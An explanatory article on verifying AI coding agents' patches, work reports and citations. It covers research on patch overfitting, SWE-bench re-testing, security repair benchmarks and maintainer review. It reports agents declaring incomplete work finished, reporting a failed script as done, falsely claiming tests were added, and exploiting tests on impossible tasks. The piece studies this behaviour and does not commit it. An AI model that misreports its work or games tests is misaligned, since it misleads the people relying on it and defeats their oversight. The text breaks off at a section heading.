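# Checking AI work after the first convincing answer: code repairs, work reports and cited claims

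## What a follow-up check examines

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming work on its own. A language model with access to a file editor and a command line reads code, changes it, runs commands and reacts to their output, often for dozens of steps. A typical job is to repair a fault that somebody has reported. The agent produces a patch, which is a set of edits to the code meant to remove the fault. Most software projects also keep a test suite, a collection of small programs that run parts of the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with what the developers expect.

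The agent usually delivers a work report with the patch, giving its own account of what it did and what it established. The work record is the underlying log of tool calls, outputs and file changes. Many agents also cite documents to support their claims. A follow-up check starts once all of this looks finished. Someone runs the code on inputs the agent never saw, compares the report with the record, or reads the cited page.

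A checker is anything that judges the work, such as a test suite, a program, another language model or a person. Checkers make two kinds of error: accepting bad work (a false accept) and rejecting good work (a false reject). A checker that approved everything would never reject good work, so neither error rate is very informative without the other.

Such verdicts are also used to train models through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a checker gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more frequent. A false accept during training therefore makes similar bad patches more likely in future.

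### Why a first impression misleads

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 regularly left parts of large, loosely specified tasks undone and then declared the tasks complete. It tended to skip the tricky parts, where nobody could tell at a glance whether the work had been done. Its reports often contained a long list of everything it had done, sometimes with check marks, but left out the gaps or mentioned them only in passing. Such a report gives the reader little reason to look for missing work.

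In one of his cases, a passing test suite added to the false impression. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to make a body of code asynchronous, so that the program could work on one job while another waited, and to allow interruptions at various points. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program calling the old ones. It implemented none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests passed because they still ran code that the agent had not changed. In its report, the agent described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old functions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether the conversion had happened, the agent said it had not. He then explicitly told it to remove the old versions, and it again did part of the job without mentioning the rest.

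In a second, simpler case, an agent ran an existing script to set up new machines. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported the task as done. Greenblatt found out when he tried to use the machines, though the errors were already in the work record.

His guess is that training is the main cause. Graders who could not easily verify work may have rewarded work that looked complete. He concedes that a lack of ability could explain part of what happened in many of his examples. He also reports no clear, deliberate lying, and says that an AI usually answers honestly when asked directly whether its work is complete, so a user can recover some of the missing information just by asking. Having a second AI system review whether the work was complete also helped him, though those reviewers sometimes believed misleading write-ups.

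This account is one researcher's experience, mostly with two models, Opus 4.5 and its successor Opus 4.6, and he describes his own use as unusual. He gives agents very hard tasks, often outside ordinary software engineering, and lets them run for a long time with no human in the loop. He expects far fewer of these problems when a programmer works closely with the agent on routine code. For tasks equally demanding relative to what the models of that time can do, he put the chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year at about 70%, and the chance that it would virtually disappear at about 45%. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks that are very difficult to check, where experts disagree and no program can determine the answer. The account is good evidence that these failures happen and of what they look like to a user, but it doesn't include the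 counts across many people's sessions needed to tell how often they happen in ordinary use.

### A constructed example

In this constructed example, a function should return the number of pages needed to display a list of *n* items at *k* items per page. It computes `n // k`. In Python, the operator `//` divides and rounds down, so `10 // 3` gives 3. But ten items at three per page need four pages, because three pages hold only nine items. The only visible test covers this input, with an expected answer of 4, and it fails.

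An agent assigned the repair changes the line to `n // k + 1` and runs the test, which now passes. It reports "fixed for all inputs, tests added" and cites the glossary in Python's documentation for its claim that `//` rounds to the nearest whole number.

With three items per page, the two versions of the function behave as follows.

| Items | Pages needed | Original, `n // k` | Patch, `n // k + 1` |
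|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The original is right when the items fill their pages exactly, and one page short otherwise. The patch fixes the cases that were one page short but breaks the ones the original got right, so it is always wrong at one item per page. A correct repair is `(n + k - 1) // k`, which matches the "pages needed" column on every row.

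**Does the code work?** A hidden test, one the agent could not see while it worked, catches the bad patch if it uses 9 items but not if it uses 11. More tests help only when they include inputs on which the code goes wrong. A differential test runs two versions of a program on the same input and compares their behaviour. Comparing the patch with a trusted repair shows differences only on the exact multiples. Comparing it with the original is of little use here, because their outputs differ on every input, including those where the task required a change. Even with a trusted repair, a difference proves a fault only if somebody has established which of the two answers the task requires.

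**Is the report true?** Answering this requires the work record. The log shows one edited line, one run of one test, and no change to any test file. It contradicts "Tests added" and does not support "Fixed for all inputs", since the agent had tried only one input. Both are unfaithful claims, meaning statements in a work report that the record contradicts or does not support. "Fixed for all inputs" would have been unsupported even if the patch had been correct.

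**Does the source support the claim?** The Python documentation's glossary exists and covers the subject, so a check that only follows the link would find nothing wrong. The checker has to read the entry. A reader's complaint posted on python.org, *Tutorial and Glossary misleading/ambiguous wording on "floor division"*, quotes the definition from the Python 3.6 glossary: "Mathematical division that rounds down to nearest integer." Without the word "down", the definition becomes the agent's false claim. The reader was complaining about this ambiguity and proposed "next lower integer" instead. For example, 11 divided by 4 is 2.75, and the nearest whole number is 3, but `11 // 4` gives 2. The operator doesn't simply cut off the fraction either, since `-4 // 3` gives -2, not -1.

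*PEP 238* (Zadka and van Rossum, 2001) proposed the change to Python's division operators that introduced `//`. The Python documentation's summary of *PEP 238* defines the result of floor division as the floor of the true quotient, which is the largest whole number not above it. Citation support means that the cited source, read in context, backs the claim attached to it. Here the source contradicts the agent's claim that `//` rounds to the nearest whole number, although the link works and the topic matches. The false claim fits the failing test because 10 divided by 3 is about 3.33, and both rounding to the nearest whole number and taking the floor give 3. A programmer who looked only at that test would see no reason to doubt the agent's explanation.

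An agent's work can be good or bad whether or not its report is true, which gives four combinations. The page-count function can illustrate all four. In each case, the agent has run the visible test and added no tests.

| | True report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| **Good work** | `(n + k - 1) // k`, with "the visible test passes; no tests added" | `(n + k - 1) // k`, with "tests added" |
| **Bad work** | `n // k + 1`, with "the visible test passes; no other input tried" | `n // k + 1`, with "fixed for all inputs, tests added" |

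Good work with a false report can cause harm later. If an agent repairs a function and falsely reports that it added tests, the maintainers believe that tests now guard the function. When somebody rewrites the line a year later and breaks it, no test fails, so they assume the code still works. No hidden test of today's code would reveal this problem. Bad work with a true report is easier to deal with, because although the code is wrong, the reader knows that the agent tried one input and can try 9 items in a few seconds.

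Running the code therefore shows which row of the table a case belongs in, and comparing the report with the record shows which column. Running the code can also refute some claims in the report. A failed test on 9 items refutes "fixed for all inputs", because that claim is about the code's behaviour, but "tests added" can only be checked against the record. The table doesn't cover the citation, since any of the four combinations could come with a source that does or does not support the claim attached to it.

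The same function shows both errors a checker can make. The visible test accepts the faulty patch, `n // k + 1`, which is a false accept. A false reject would occur if somebody added a test that expects one page for an empty list, perhaps because their own website shows a blank page in that case. The task asked only for the number of pages needed, so the correct repair returns 0 and would fail this test, while the faulty patch returns 1 and would pass.

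### Plausible and correct patches

Researchers on automated program repair ran into this gap well before language models wrote patches. Many repair systems of the early 2010s used a method called generate-and-validate, in which a search procedure made many small edits to a faulty program, ran the test suite on each candidate and kept those that passed. GenProg, the best known, scored each candidate by the tests it passed, then recombined and mutated the better ones. Its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 faults in real C programs.

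In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined GenProg's reported patches. For 37 of the 55 faults, none of the patches produced the right output even on the inputs in the test suite. Some of the acceptance scripts had checked only whether the program ended with exit code 0, which conventionally means "no error", and not what it printed. The other 18 faults had a plausible patch, which the paper defines as one that gives correct outputs for all inputs in the suite. A correct patch must do what the task requires on all relevant inputs and break nothing else. By that standard, GenProg had repaired 2 of the 105 faults.

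Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. If a test fails because some piece of code misbehaves, and no other test needs that code, removing it makes the suite pass. Some of these deletions took out features that users wanted or opened new security holes. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 faults and correct ones for 3, at least as many of each as GenProg or either of the two other systems in the study.

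Stronger tests stopped GenProg from accepting bad patches but did not help it find correct ones. The researchers repaired the acceptance scripts, added tests that exposed each bad patch and ran the system again on those faults. It produced no patches. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) points to one reason: the correct patches that two later systems, SPR and Prophet, found for these faults required edits that GenProg could not make.

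Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) tested the same concern in a controlled experiment, reported in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs from an introductory programming course. Each program had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's specification, and the researchers generated the other, mostly with an automatic tool, to cover every branch of a model solution. A repair system used one suite to produce a patch, and the researchers evaluated the patch on the other. The median GenProg patch passed 100% of the tests that had guided it, which it had to pass to count as a repair, but only 75% of the held-out tests. They called this overfitting, a term from machine learning, because the patch fits the tests used to produce it but fails to generalise.

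They also found that when a program already passed most of its tests, the repair tools were more likely to lower its score on the held-out suite than to raise it. In the page-count example, `n // k + 1` similarly breaks inputs that used to work. The students also overfitted when they repaired their own programs, and neither tool did significantly better than the students. The model solutions were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the 75% figure is weak evidence about large software. The same design is still used, with hidden tests checking a coding agent's patch as the held-out suite checked these repairs.

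The vocabulary is still in use too. In 2025 ISSTA, the conference that published the study by Qi and colleagues, featured the study in a most-influential-paper talk. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) applied the term "plausible patch" to the output of AI coding tools. Their definition is slightly broader and now more convenient: a patch is plausible if it passes whatever validation it faces, whether or not it is correct. They distinguished "plausible" from "correct" for the old reason, that test suites are rarely exhaustive, and estimated that roughly one in nine plausible patches from the three tools they studied was wrong.

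## Running repaired code against stronger tests

SWE-bench, the benchmark on which Wang and colleagues studied their three tools, applies hidden tests to 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as an issue (a fault report or request) filed on the code-hosting site GitHub. The project's developers resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code, which included both the repair and tests. The benchmark uses those tests to check repairs.

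Many published scores are for SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI released in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI dropped those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

### How SWE-bench judges a repair

1. The evaluator restores the project to its state just before the developers' repair and gives the agent this code with the text of the issue. The tests from the pull request stay hidden.
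2. The agent explores the code, makes its edits and returns a patch.
3. The evaluator applies the patch to the old code and adds the developers' test changes.
4. The evaluator runs the test files that the pull request changed.
5. The patch counts as a success only if it passes all the tests that the benchmark specifies for the task.

Some of these are fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass after the developers' repair. They show whether the agent removed the reported fault. The rest are pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the developers' repair and catch patches that break something else. In the page-count example, the visible test with 10 items is a fail-to-pass test. A test with 9 items would be a pass-to-pass test, because the original code already gave the right answer, and `n // k + 1` would have failed it.

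GenProg could search for edits that passed the tests used to judge it. An agent on SWE-bench can't do that because the tests are hidden, so when a bad patch passes, the usual reason is that the tests never exercise the faulty behaviour. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) attribute this weakness to the fact that developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular repair and didn't need them to reject other people's wrong repairs.

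Many agents also write their own tests, but these are a poor substitute for hidden ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies and benchmarks, describes an experiment on 449 tasks that used model-generated tests. Of 229 first-attempt patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed the generated tests, 50 (21.8%) failed the hidden ones, as did 58 of 176 (33.0%) from GPT-4o. After the models revised their patches in response to the generated tests, more patches passed those tests, but the share of passing patches that failed the hidden evaluation rose to 25.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 35.9% for GPT-4o. One plausible reason is that a model that misreads an issue can write the same misreading into both the patch and the test.

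### Re-testing patches that had already passed

Wang and colleagues started from 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified: 311 from CodeStory, 301 from LearnByInteract and 265 from OpenHands. They began with the check that took the least effort. The benchmark runs only the test files that the pull request changed, which in a large project leaves out many others. The researchers ran all of those other files on both the agent's patch and the developers' repair, and looked for tests that passed with the developers' repair but failed with the agent's patch. They repeated each such test 20 times on the developers' version to exclude flaky tests, which pass or fail at random, and ignored tests that only check coding style.

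The omitted tests exposed 68 bad patches, or 7.8% of the total, and removing those patches lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average. In one Django task, CodeStory's patch changed how the program encodes session data in a way that an existing decoding function couldn't handle. Django already had a test for that function, in a file the pull request had not touched.

The researchers then looked for behaviour that no existing test covered. They built PatchDiff, which compares an agent's patch with the developers' repair by trying to find a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It first runs the existing tests to find which functions lead to the changed code, and selects up to ten that reach it most directly. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then receives both patches and the relevant surrounding code and writes candidate tests. The model gets two rounds to repair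 tests that fail under both versions. PatchDiff runs each remaining test 20 times on each version and discards those whose results don't differ consistently between the two.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), 215 of which had passed the developers' full test suite. The researchers also tried two general-purpose test generators on the 133 patches whose Python version the generators supported. Neither found any differences, while PatchDiff found one for 56 patches. This comparison somewhat overstates PatchDiff's advantage, because one generator produced tests for only 3 of the patches and the other for only 40. But PatchDiff was also better suited to the task, because it looked for differences between two patches instead of trying to cover as much code as possible.

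A patch can differ from the developers' repair and still be correct, so the researchers examined a sample of 77 differing patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the remaining 51.

One of the incorrect patches was for SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library. SymPy crashed with an error about imaginary numbers when a user created a point with ordinary coordinates while automatic evaluation was off. CodeStory's patch skipped the check for imaginary numbers whenever evaluation was off, which stopped the false error but also made SymPy accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary. PatchDiff exposed the fault with a test that created such a point, which the developers' version correctly rejected. Half of the 22 incorrect patches broke existing behaviour in this way. Six others repaired the reported fault for only some inputs, three made harmful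 changes unrelated to the issue, and two contained plain coding mistakes.

One case, from the plotting library Matplotlib, remained undecided. A bug prevented users from saving a figure object to a file. CodeStory's patch saved the figure without its canvas, the object it is drawn on, and did not restore the canvas when the user loaded the figure again. The developers' repair kept the canvas accessible after loading. The issue required only that saving work, so the researchers had no basis for calling CodeStory's behaviour wrong.

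If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 differing patches are incorrect. Another 23 patches failed the developers' tests but were missed by PatchDiff's search, which brings the estimate to roughly 97 of 877, or 11%, the one in nine mentioned earlier. The paper reports that this inflates the tools' scores by 6.4 percentage points in its main text and 6.2 in its abstract. The 11% estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, it would be about 31%, so 11% is better read as a low estimate than as a midpoint.

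*UTBoost* (2025) also reports that the evaluation software sometimes recorded the wrong result when it read the test logs. According to Wu and colleagues, correcting this changed the verdict on 64 patches in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller subset of the benchmark, and on 79 in Verified, before anybody added a test. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) relied on reading patches and studied a single tool, SWE-Agent with GPT-4, on the unfiltered benchmark. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that a manual analysis of 251 patches from that tool found that 12.75% were incorrect but had passed. This is close to the PatchDiff estimate, though the tasks include many that Verified later excluded.

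### Newer tests and newer agents

Yu and colleagues built SWE-ABS to make it harder for faulty repairs to pass tests. The system first identifies the lines of code that a repair affects and writes tests for those that the existing tests don't cover. A language model then writes deliberately faulty versions of the developers' repair that still pass every test so far, and the system generates new tests to reject them.

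The second stage matters because a test can run a line of code without checking what the line does. Tests written without either stage exposed at least one bad patch on 190 of the 500 Verified tasks. Covering skipped lines raised that number only to 198, while using the faulty versions raised it to 251.

The researchers applied the final tests to 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. UTBoost's added tests rejected only 105 of the same patches. The number of errors found depended heavily on the tests used, so neither count directly measures how many patches are wrong.

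Some of the new tests were also unfair. The researchers inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks where an added test required a detail specific to the developers' repair. The 19.8% figure was calculated after they corrected those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2%. Yu and colleagues call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that it is the share of tasks that had a bad added test. A false-negative rate would be the share of good patches that the tests rejected.

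Deciding whether a rejected patch is actually wrong remains difficult. One Django task involved passing a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must contain text. The developers' repair converted the password to text first. Twenty-five accepted patches did not, so they fail when the password is stored as a number. The original test used only a text password. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as incorrect, which is reasonable if numeric passwords are valid settings, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords. They also assigned each of 100 rejected patches to a type of error, most often faulty logic (47) or an incomplete repair (35), whereas Wang and colleagues had left two thirds of their sample undecided. The two samples came from different tests, but the contrast suggests that the researchers may also have applied different standards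 to unclear requirements.

Harder tasks do not necessarily have stronger tests. The same team strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer repairs in several programming languages. Agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on Verified. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives a simple example of a gap in such tests. In a Django task, the developers tested the output of a function that escapes special characters in text, but no test covered the code that later processes web addresses in that text. A repair that omitted the necessary change to the address code still passed.

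Generating tests that sort good patches from bad ones is much harder than generating a test for the original fault. Wu and colleagues discuss SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that evaluates generated tests on 619 tasks with a large pool of candidate patches. The best system's tests distinguished the old code from the developers' repair on 59.3% of tasks, but they also judged every sampled patch correctly on only 9.2%. One wrong verdict fails a task under this second measure, and the reference verdicts come from the original benchmarks' tests, which may contain errors.

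### Tests that reject correct repairs

Adding tests to a fixed set of patches can only reduce the number that pass, so it is easy to mistake a stricter test suite for a more accurate one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit that looked for tests that reject correct patches. OpenAI selected 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. It concluded that at least 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

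In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details that a correct repair didn't need. One task was to make a code-diagramming tool read Python's type annotations. The hidden tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. A patch that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail before the tests checked any of its behaviour.

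In another 18.8% of audited tasks, the tests checked functionality that the description didn't request. One SymPy task described a missing solution to an equation, but its tests came from a pull request that resolved three issues. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two issues. The remaining 5.1% of audited tasks had other flaws.

The 59.4% figure covers only 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI chose because models often failed them. A test that requires a function name the task never mentions makes models fail, so such tests will be unusually common in this group. The figure amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. The audit gives no count for the other 362. o3 solved those consistently, so their tests can be passed, but they may still reject some correct repairs or accept bad ones.

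Some models passed flawed tests anyway. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the information given. In one, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Every model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks, which indicates that it had seen those tasks in training. Passing a hidden test may therefore show that a model remembers the project's history, and a model without that memory may fail with equally good code.

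OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. After AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher made the final decisions and classed 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). A separate review, in which five software engineers examined each flagged task, classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall, and it withdrew its recommendation.

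This estimate does use the whole public set as its denominator, but it still depends on the filter because the reviewers did not examine the 445 tasks that the filter did not select. Good patches could fail some of the tasks counted as "broken" because the tests were too strict or the descriptions were misleading or incomplete. Incomplete patches could pass others because the tests checked too little of the requested feature. The engineers named weak coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent-assisted review found it in 4.1%.

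These audits affect how to read the re-testing studies because false accepts and false rejects may partly cancel in a benchmark's average score, but they affect different tasks and so do not cancel for any individual patch. An earlier study of Java repairs, recounted by Wu and colleagues, shows the same problem in differential testing. Generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that previous researchers had labelled correct. On inspection, ten of the 16 had been mislabelled and six were false alarms.

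### Security repairs

A security vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit, for example to read memory that a program should keep private. Security researchers often have an input known to trigger the fault, which SWE-bench lacks. They can also compile the program with a sanitizer, a tool that detects illegal memory operations and stops the program. With both, they can run unusually strict checks that build on one another.

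The simplest check replays the input that caused the original crash to see whether the program still crashes. A broader check uses fuzzing, which runs the program on large numbers of automatically varied inputs to look for other crashes. The strictest compares the patched program with a reference repair on ordinary, harmless inputs and looks for differences in behaviour. The first two checks can show that a patch failed, but, as *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) explains, passing them does not show that the underlying fault is gone, because the program may still reach it by another route.

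A vulnerability in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language, shows what each stage can catch. mruby first translates a program into simpler instructions, then runs them. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the translator should pack them into one array, but a wrong number in its code meant that it sometimes didn't. The part of mruby that runs the instructions then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array and read memory it shouldn't have. The developers corrected the number. An AI agent instead added a check at the place where the program had crashed, to confirm that the value was an array.

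With the agent's patch, replaying the original input no longer causes a crash. But the patch protects only one of several routines that read arguments, and a similar call through another routine still triggers the illegal read. Broader crash testing can find that. A third input, whose first argument is a real array, passes the agent's check without crashing. The program then treats that array as the complete list of arguments and silently computes the wrong result, which only a comparison of outputs would reveal.

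In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used this example to motivate a benchmark of 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. They tested 11 agents, including general-purpose coding agents and the top three systems from a government competition. They checked the reference repairs by hand, discarding those that did not remove the root cause and stripping out unrelated changes. To pass the full evaluation, a patch had to withstand the crashing inputs produced by fuzzing, match the reference repair on harmless inputs without triggering the sanitizer, and pass the project's working unit tests.

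| Checks applied | Share of tasks that the top three agents passed |
|---|---|
| Original triggering input | above 97% |
| Plus further crashing inputs from fuzzing | 75–82% |
| Plus comparison with the reference repair and unit tests | roughly half |

Across all 11 agents, replaying only the original input overstated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent. These results show that the simplest check is weak, but Shen and colleagues deliberately chose cases prone to superficial repairs, including only vulnerabilities whose correct repair lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. The gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of vulnerabilities.

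However, agents often change a function listed in the crash report. On an older benchmark with 300 tasks, the agent Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 81% of its patches, and it passed the original validation on 97.3% of the tasks. In 92 of the tasks, the developers had made their repair outside the listed functions. On those tasks, 64% of the agent's patches changed a listed function and still passed.

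The government competition was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA from 2023 to 2025. In its final, seven teams' systems had about 143 hours to find and repair vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects without human intervention. The organisers had inserted most of the 63 vulnerabilities so that models could not have seen the repairs in training. They tested each patch against the triggering inputs from all the teams. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), they also inspected submissions by hand afterwards.

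Team Atlanta built the winning system. The team's own account, *ATLANTIS* (2025), reports plausible patches for 42 vulnerabilities, of which the organisers credited 31. After the event, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran two simpler agents on the same 63 vulnerabilities for *SoK*, their study of the competition. Each agent received the triggering inputs and had several attempts. Automatic checks tested whether the program compiled, the crash was gone and functional tests passed. Two experts then assessed the patches.

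| Agent | Vulnerabilities with a patch that passed automatic checks | Still judged correct after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta's competition system | 42 | 31 |
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 31 |

Comparing figures within each row is more useful than ranking the rows, because the systems were tested under different conditions. Team Atlanta's system had to find vulnerabilities and manage its own computing resources during the competition, while the other two received the triggering inputs in a laboratory setting. Of Claude Code's 53 apparent successes, 20 (38%) failed inspection, as did 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%). Zhang and colleagues used 2025 versions of the agents, and ran MultiRetrieval with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these rates don't describe current systems.

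Many of the bad patches removed the symptom but not the cause. For instance, agents often stopped an infinite loop by capping the number of repetitions instead of correcting the condition that kept it going. Other patches stopped the crash but changed something users might need. In two examples that the functional tests did not cover, a patch to an image library produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and a patch to a file-compression library rewrote links inside archives when it should only have checked that they were safe.

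Zhang and colleagues, who counted differently, found that two of the more accurate finalists still got 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. The more accurate systems generally replayed several inputs that triggered the vulnerability, fuzzed the program after patching it or asked a language model to criticise the patch. One system that fuzzed for five minutes submitted no incorrect patches, though its strict filtering and the particular vulnerabilities it attempted probably helped.

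A repair can also pass a fixed set of tests and still fail against an attacker who studies it. *P2Patch* (2026) had an AI system attack each accepted patch by looking for another way to exploit the same vulnerability. Across 101 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, the system got past an accepted patch in 41% of runs. Giving the repair system each new attack and asking for another patch improved results on held-out security tests. The developers describe the method as bounded testing and do not claim that the final patches are complete.

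### Tasks that no honest patch can pass

All of these studies start with a patch that passed and check whether it was good enough. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) removes the uncertainty by changing coding tasks so that a solution that follows the instructions cannot pass. In the page-count example, the instructions could ask for the number of pages needed while a test expected 5 pages for 10 items at three per page. A correct function would return 4 and fail. If an agent passed, an evaluator would know that it had violated the instructions to satisfy the test, without having to judge the quality of its code.

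The benchmark therefore measures models' tendency to exploit tests. Leading models did so frequently on the impossible tasks, and stronger models generally did so more often. These results date from October 2025, and the models tested then are no longer the strongest. The results also don't measure how often a model would exploit a test when an honest solution was available, since an agent that cannot succeed honestly has more reason to cheat. Even so, the design avoids a serious limitation of ordinary benchmarks, where a passing result can come from either a good repair or an exploited test.

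This only works if the task is known to be impossible and the evaluator intended it to be. Some tasks in SWE-bench Verified are nearly impossible by accident, such as those whose tests require a function name that the task doesn't mention. GPT-5.2's success on such tasks was evidence of memory rather than of deliberately violating the instructions. Either behavior can show up when a model passes a task that should have been out of reach, but would go unnoticed if it passed an ordinary one.

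### What running the code leaves open

A differential test of the page-count patch takes only a few lines:

```python
k = 3
wrong = [n for n in range(31)
         if n // k + 1 != (n + k - 1) // k]
print(len(wrong))  # 11
```

For list lengths from 0 to 30 and three items per page, the agent's patch differs from the correct repair on 11 of 31 inputs, the multiples of 3. The original function was wrong on the other 20, so the patch is still right more often than the code it replaced.

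One randomly chosen hidden test from this range would catch the mistake in the patch about 35% of the time, and three independently chosen tests would catch it about 73% of the time. At ten items per page, only four inputs in the same range expose the mistake, so one random test would catch it about 13% of the time. The mistake is the same in both cases, but the chance of finding it depends on how the tester chooses the inputs.

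At 50 items per page, the two functions still differ in this range only on the empty list. The right answer there depends on whether the task counts pages needed or pages shown, which can't be determined by running either function. The same problem left 51 patches undecided in the PatchDiff study.

The example also relies on already having a correct repair. PatchDiff, SWE-ABS and PatchBench all compare agents' work with a repair that people have written or checked, but someone who asks an agent to fix a new fault usually has no such repair. The old program can sometimes serve as a partial reference. A security repair should usually leave ordinary behaviour unchanged, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of vulnerability repair, describes a tool that compares the patched program with the original to check this. The comparison helps to find accidental changes, but it can't show what the program should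 do in the cases it used to get wrong.

Running a program doesn't show everything a user may want to know about a patch. Two patches can give identical outputs even if one is clear and the other is so convoluted that the project's maintainers would refuse it. Shen and colleagues found that an average of 25% of agents' patches on the older security benchmark closely resembled the developers' published repairs. Running such a patch can show that it works, but not whether the agent could have repaired a fault whose solution it had never seen. Checking claims about what the agent did, such as having run the full test suite, still requires the work record.

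## Expert review of repairs that pass their tests

A project's maintainers decide which changes enter its code. When they accept a pull request, they merge it into the main version that everybody else builds on. They also have to look after the code for years, so they may refuse a patch that works. Suppose an agent repaired the page-count function by pasting `(n + k - 1) // k` into each of the twelve places that call it. Every page count would be right, but a maintainer would probably still send the patch back.

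A reviewer can therefore refuse a patch because it doesn't work, which contradicts the test results, or because it works but isn't an acceptable contribution. The second reason is not evidence against the tests, which only measure behaviour.

### METR's study with maintainers

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four active maintainers to review patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified as if deciding whether to merge them. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The 296 AI-written patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and the 31 that had failed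 were included as a side check.

METR put the patches on GitHub in private copies of the projects, restored to their state at the time of each issue, and didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written the patches. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a reason for any refusal, and estimated how close it was to something they would merge. They didn't have continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that a project normally runs on every contribution, so METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had properly prompted the agents to write any.

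To measure how consistent the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 of the human-written patches that had originally resolved these issues. The projects had merged all of them, but the maintainers now accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model with a raw merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%, which means the maintainers accepted its work half as often as the human work.

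On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply the following averages.

| | Passed the tests | Maintainers would merge |
|---|---|---|
| Human patches | 100% | 68% |
| AI patches, raw | about 58% | about 23% |
| AI patches, adjusted | about 58% | about 34% (23 ÷ 0.68) |

The maintainers refused about 60% of the patches that passed (35 of every 58), or a little over 40% after the adjustment (24 of every 58). METR describes the adjusted result as "roughly half", which is slightly high on these averages but well within the uncertainty. The 68% comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in that number. Its rough 95% interval is 54% to 81%, so the adjusted share of refusals could be anywhere from a quarter to a half.

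In calculating the merge rates, METR also assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that fails the tests. METR checked 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch on only one issue. Correcting for that rate barely changed the results. In its audit, OpenAI found many more tasks whose tests can reject good repairs, so the maintainers' true acceptance rate may be somewhat higher than METR's estimate.

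### Which refusals contradict the tests

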